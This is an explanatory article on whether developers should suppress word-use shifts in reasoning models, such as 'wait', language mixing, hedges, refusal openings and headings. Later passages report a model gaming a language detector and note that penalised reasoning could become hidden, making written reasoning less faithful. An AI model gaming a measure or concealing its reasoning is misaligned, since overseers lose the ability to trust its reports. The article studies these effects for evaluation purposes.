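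Two studies from April 2026 examined language mixing that models did on their own. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analysed over 80,000 chains of reasoning. Correct answers were more common when the switched words were accurate and the languages were more evenly mixed, and less common when the model switched very often. In an initial set of 7,000, the frequency of switching had no significant effect. *x1* (2026) found slightly larger gains on two mathematics benchmarks among responses where mixing had increased than among those where it had decreased. These associations don't show that mixing caused the better answers, but they suggest that a simple count of switches is a poor measure of the harm.

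### Suppressing "wait"

DeepSeek-AI counted ten words that suggest checking, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested whether already trained models need these words. They listed words that often began a new stretch of reasoning, such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively", and blocked nearly every token that contained one of them. The table shows accuracy before and after blocking, averaged over five runs.

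| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% to 95.5% | 73.3% to 71.3% | 66.7% to 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% to 96.0% | 70.0% to 69.3% | 59.3% to 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% to 96.7% | 81.3% to 83.3% | 66.7% to 64.4% | 13–16% |

Each AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and no AIME score changed by much more than that. Scores rose by an average of about 1.2 points across all nine comparisons. Part of the gain may come from the test's limit of 32,768 tokens. Solutions that reached the limit before the reasoning ended counted as wrong, and shorter reasoning is less likely to reach it.

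The losses were larger on some visual tasks. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, one model's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5% and another's from 32% to 28%. The first model's reasoning became 60% shorter, which suggests that the block removed useful steps as well as repetition.

The models' accuracy depended much more on their reasoning than on the words that often introduce it. Blocking those words didn't stop the models from checking their work, though in an example that Wang and colleagues examined, the model did so at fewer points. A prompt designed to skip the reasoning altogether reduced QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.3% to 46.7%.

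*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tried a narrower block, removing "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability. Such uses more often led the model to confirm something it had already got right. This block also shortened the output without reducing performance, and the model could still use other words to introduce a check when needed.

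Both studies blocked words in models that had already learned to check their reasoning. Penalising "wait" during training could have a different effect, because a model might never learn to do the checking that the word introduces.

### Hedges, refusals and formatting

A test of accuracy can miss other kinds of loss. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and writes "probably" in 300 of the answers. It is right in 60% of those and 95% of the rest, so 120 of its 155 errors are in answers with "probably". A reader who checks only those answers will find most of the errors. If a developer removes the word, accuracy stays at 84.5%, but the reader no longer knows which answers to check. If the hedged answers were right as often as the others, the word would not help the reader find errors, and removing it would do no harm.

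The first words of a refusal may affect what follows, because the model continues from what it has already written. After "I'm sorry, but", a refusal is the natural continuation. If a sampler blocks this opening, the model could refuse in different words or give an answer that the developer wanted it to withhold, and counting apologies wouldn't show which it had done.

Headings and lists can help a reader find one step in a long set of instructions, but they only get in the way in a two-sentence answer. UNMASK found that preferences for formatting vary with the task, but preferences don't show whether formatting helps people use the text. A better test would measure how quickly and accurately people find a particular fact in the same text with and without headings.

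### Losing a warning sign

An overused word that doesn't help readers can still help developers, because it may be the first visible sign of a faulty reward. OpenAI found a reward that favoured creature metaphors because people noticed how often its models mentioned goblins. If OpenAI had only deleted "goblin" from responses, the complaints might have stopped while the reward continued to favour other creatures.

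Removing a shift in word use can hide another effect of the same training that may matter more. Suppose a reward model favours responses that sound expert, and training on it makes a model write "underscore" more often and state uncertain claims more confidently. Removing "underscore" from the output makes the text look normal, which gives the developer one less reason to investigate, but leaves the overconfidence in place.

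A model can also learn to satisfy a measurement without changing the behaviour it is meant to measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues retrained a model with an earlier method that combined a language reward with another language model's judgement of the reasoning. The language reward came from an automatic detector that classified each response as a whole. The model learned to include enough of the target language to pass, while much of its reasoning was still in English and Chinese. When the researchers counted only correct solutions with at least 80% of their steps in the target language, this model scored 38.2%. Raising the threshold to 95% lowered its score to 22.9%, but lowered the gradual method's score only from 37.9% to 34.3%.

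*AdaMame* (2026) describes the same weakness in a common measure of language consistency. The measure depends only on a text's main language, so reasoning that often switches languages can get a perfect score of 1.0. *AdaMame* addresses this by also checking individual lines and words.

Some reward faults don't produce any conspicuous word. In one of DeepSeek-AI's runs with a helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems from Codeforces fell. The developers could see the fault only because they were also measuring that performance, which the reward model didn't score.

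A developer can hide a word from users and still keep the warning that its overuse provides. The Antislop sampler, for example, has to detect a banned phrase before deleting it, so it could record each deletion. If the number of deletions rises from one release to the next, the model's preference for the phrase is growing, even though users never see the phrase. Counting a word in training data before filtering it out serves the same purpose.

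Reasoning needs particular care. If training penalises something a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out while still acting on it. The written reasoning would then be a poorer record of how the model reached its answer.

### A test before removing a shift

Before deciding whether to remove a shift, a developer should compare at least three versions of the model: one left unchanged, one with the shift removed, and one with a similar change to word use that nobody suspects is distorted. If the developer wants to block "wait", the third version could block other words that are about equally common and appear in similar places. If the second version loses more than the third, the extra loss is more likely to come from losing "wait" than from the general effect of blocking words.

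Blocking a word while the model writes is a quick first test, but it only shows whether the finished model depends on the word. A developer who plans to change the reward also needs training runs from the same checkpoint with and without the change. A gradual change is worth trying too, because an abrupt change reduced accuracy much more than a gradual one in the experiments with reasoning languages.

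The tests should cover several kinds of task, because a shift can improve performance on some and reduce it on others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math models almost entirely stopped reasoning in computer code during reinforcement learning and reasoned in prose instead. Their performance improved on the AIME and MATH500 benchmarks, where prose had worked better from the start, but fell on the Minerva benchmark, where code had worked better. The researchers suggest that the change of method explains both results. Someone who tested only on AIME would have seen no reason to preserve reasoning in code.

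The table applies the test to the shifts discussed above.

| Shift | What to remove | What to measure | Result that would justify keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | The word, replaced by a synonym | Comprehension and blind reader preferences | Readers understand or like the text less without it |
| Language mixing | Switches in the reasoning | Accuracy by subject and language, and whether readers can follow | The lost accuracy matters more than the gain in readability |
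| "Wait" | The word alone, then the check it introduces | Accuracy, length and errors caught | The model catches fewer errors without the word |
| "Probably" | The hedge | How often answers with and without it are right | Hedged answers are wrong more often |
| "I'm sorry, but" | The opening words | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | The model complies with more harmful requests |
| Headings | The headings, with the text unchanged | How quickly and accurately readers find facts | Readers find facts faster or more accurately with them |

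The developer should decide in advance how large a loss would matter. Suppose the limit is one percentage point of accuracy. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss, compared with the control version, lies above one point, the shift is worth keeping unless removing it brings a larger benefit. If the whole interval lies below one point, accuracy is no reason to keep the shift. If the interval includes one point, the test is inconclusive.

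A small benchmark often can't show whether removing a shift lowers accuracy. If one version of a model is right and the other wrong on 10% of problems, a test with 500 problems gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.8 points for the difference in accuracy. Narrowing this to ±1 point takes about 3,800 problems. A developer who can't run a test that large could remove the overused word only from the final answer. DeepSeek-AI did something similar when it scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.
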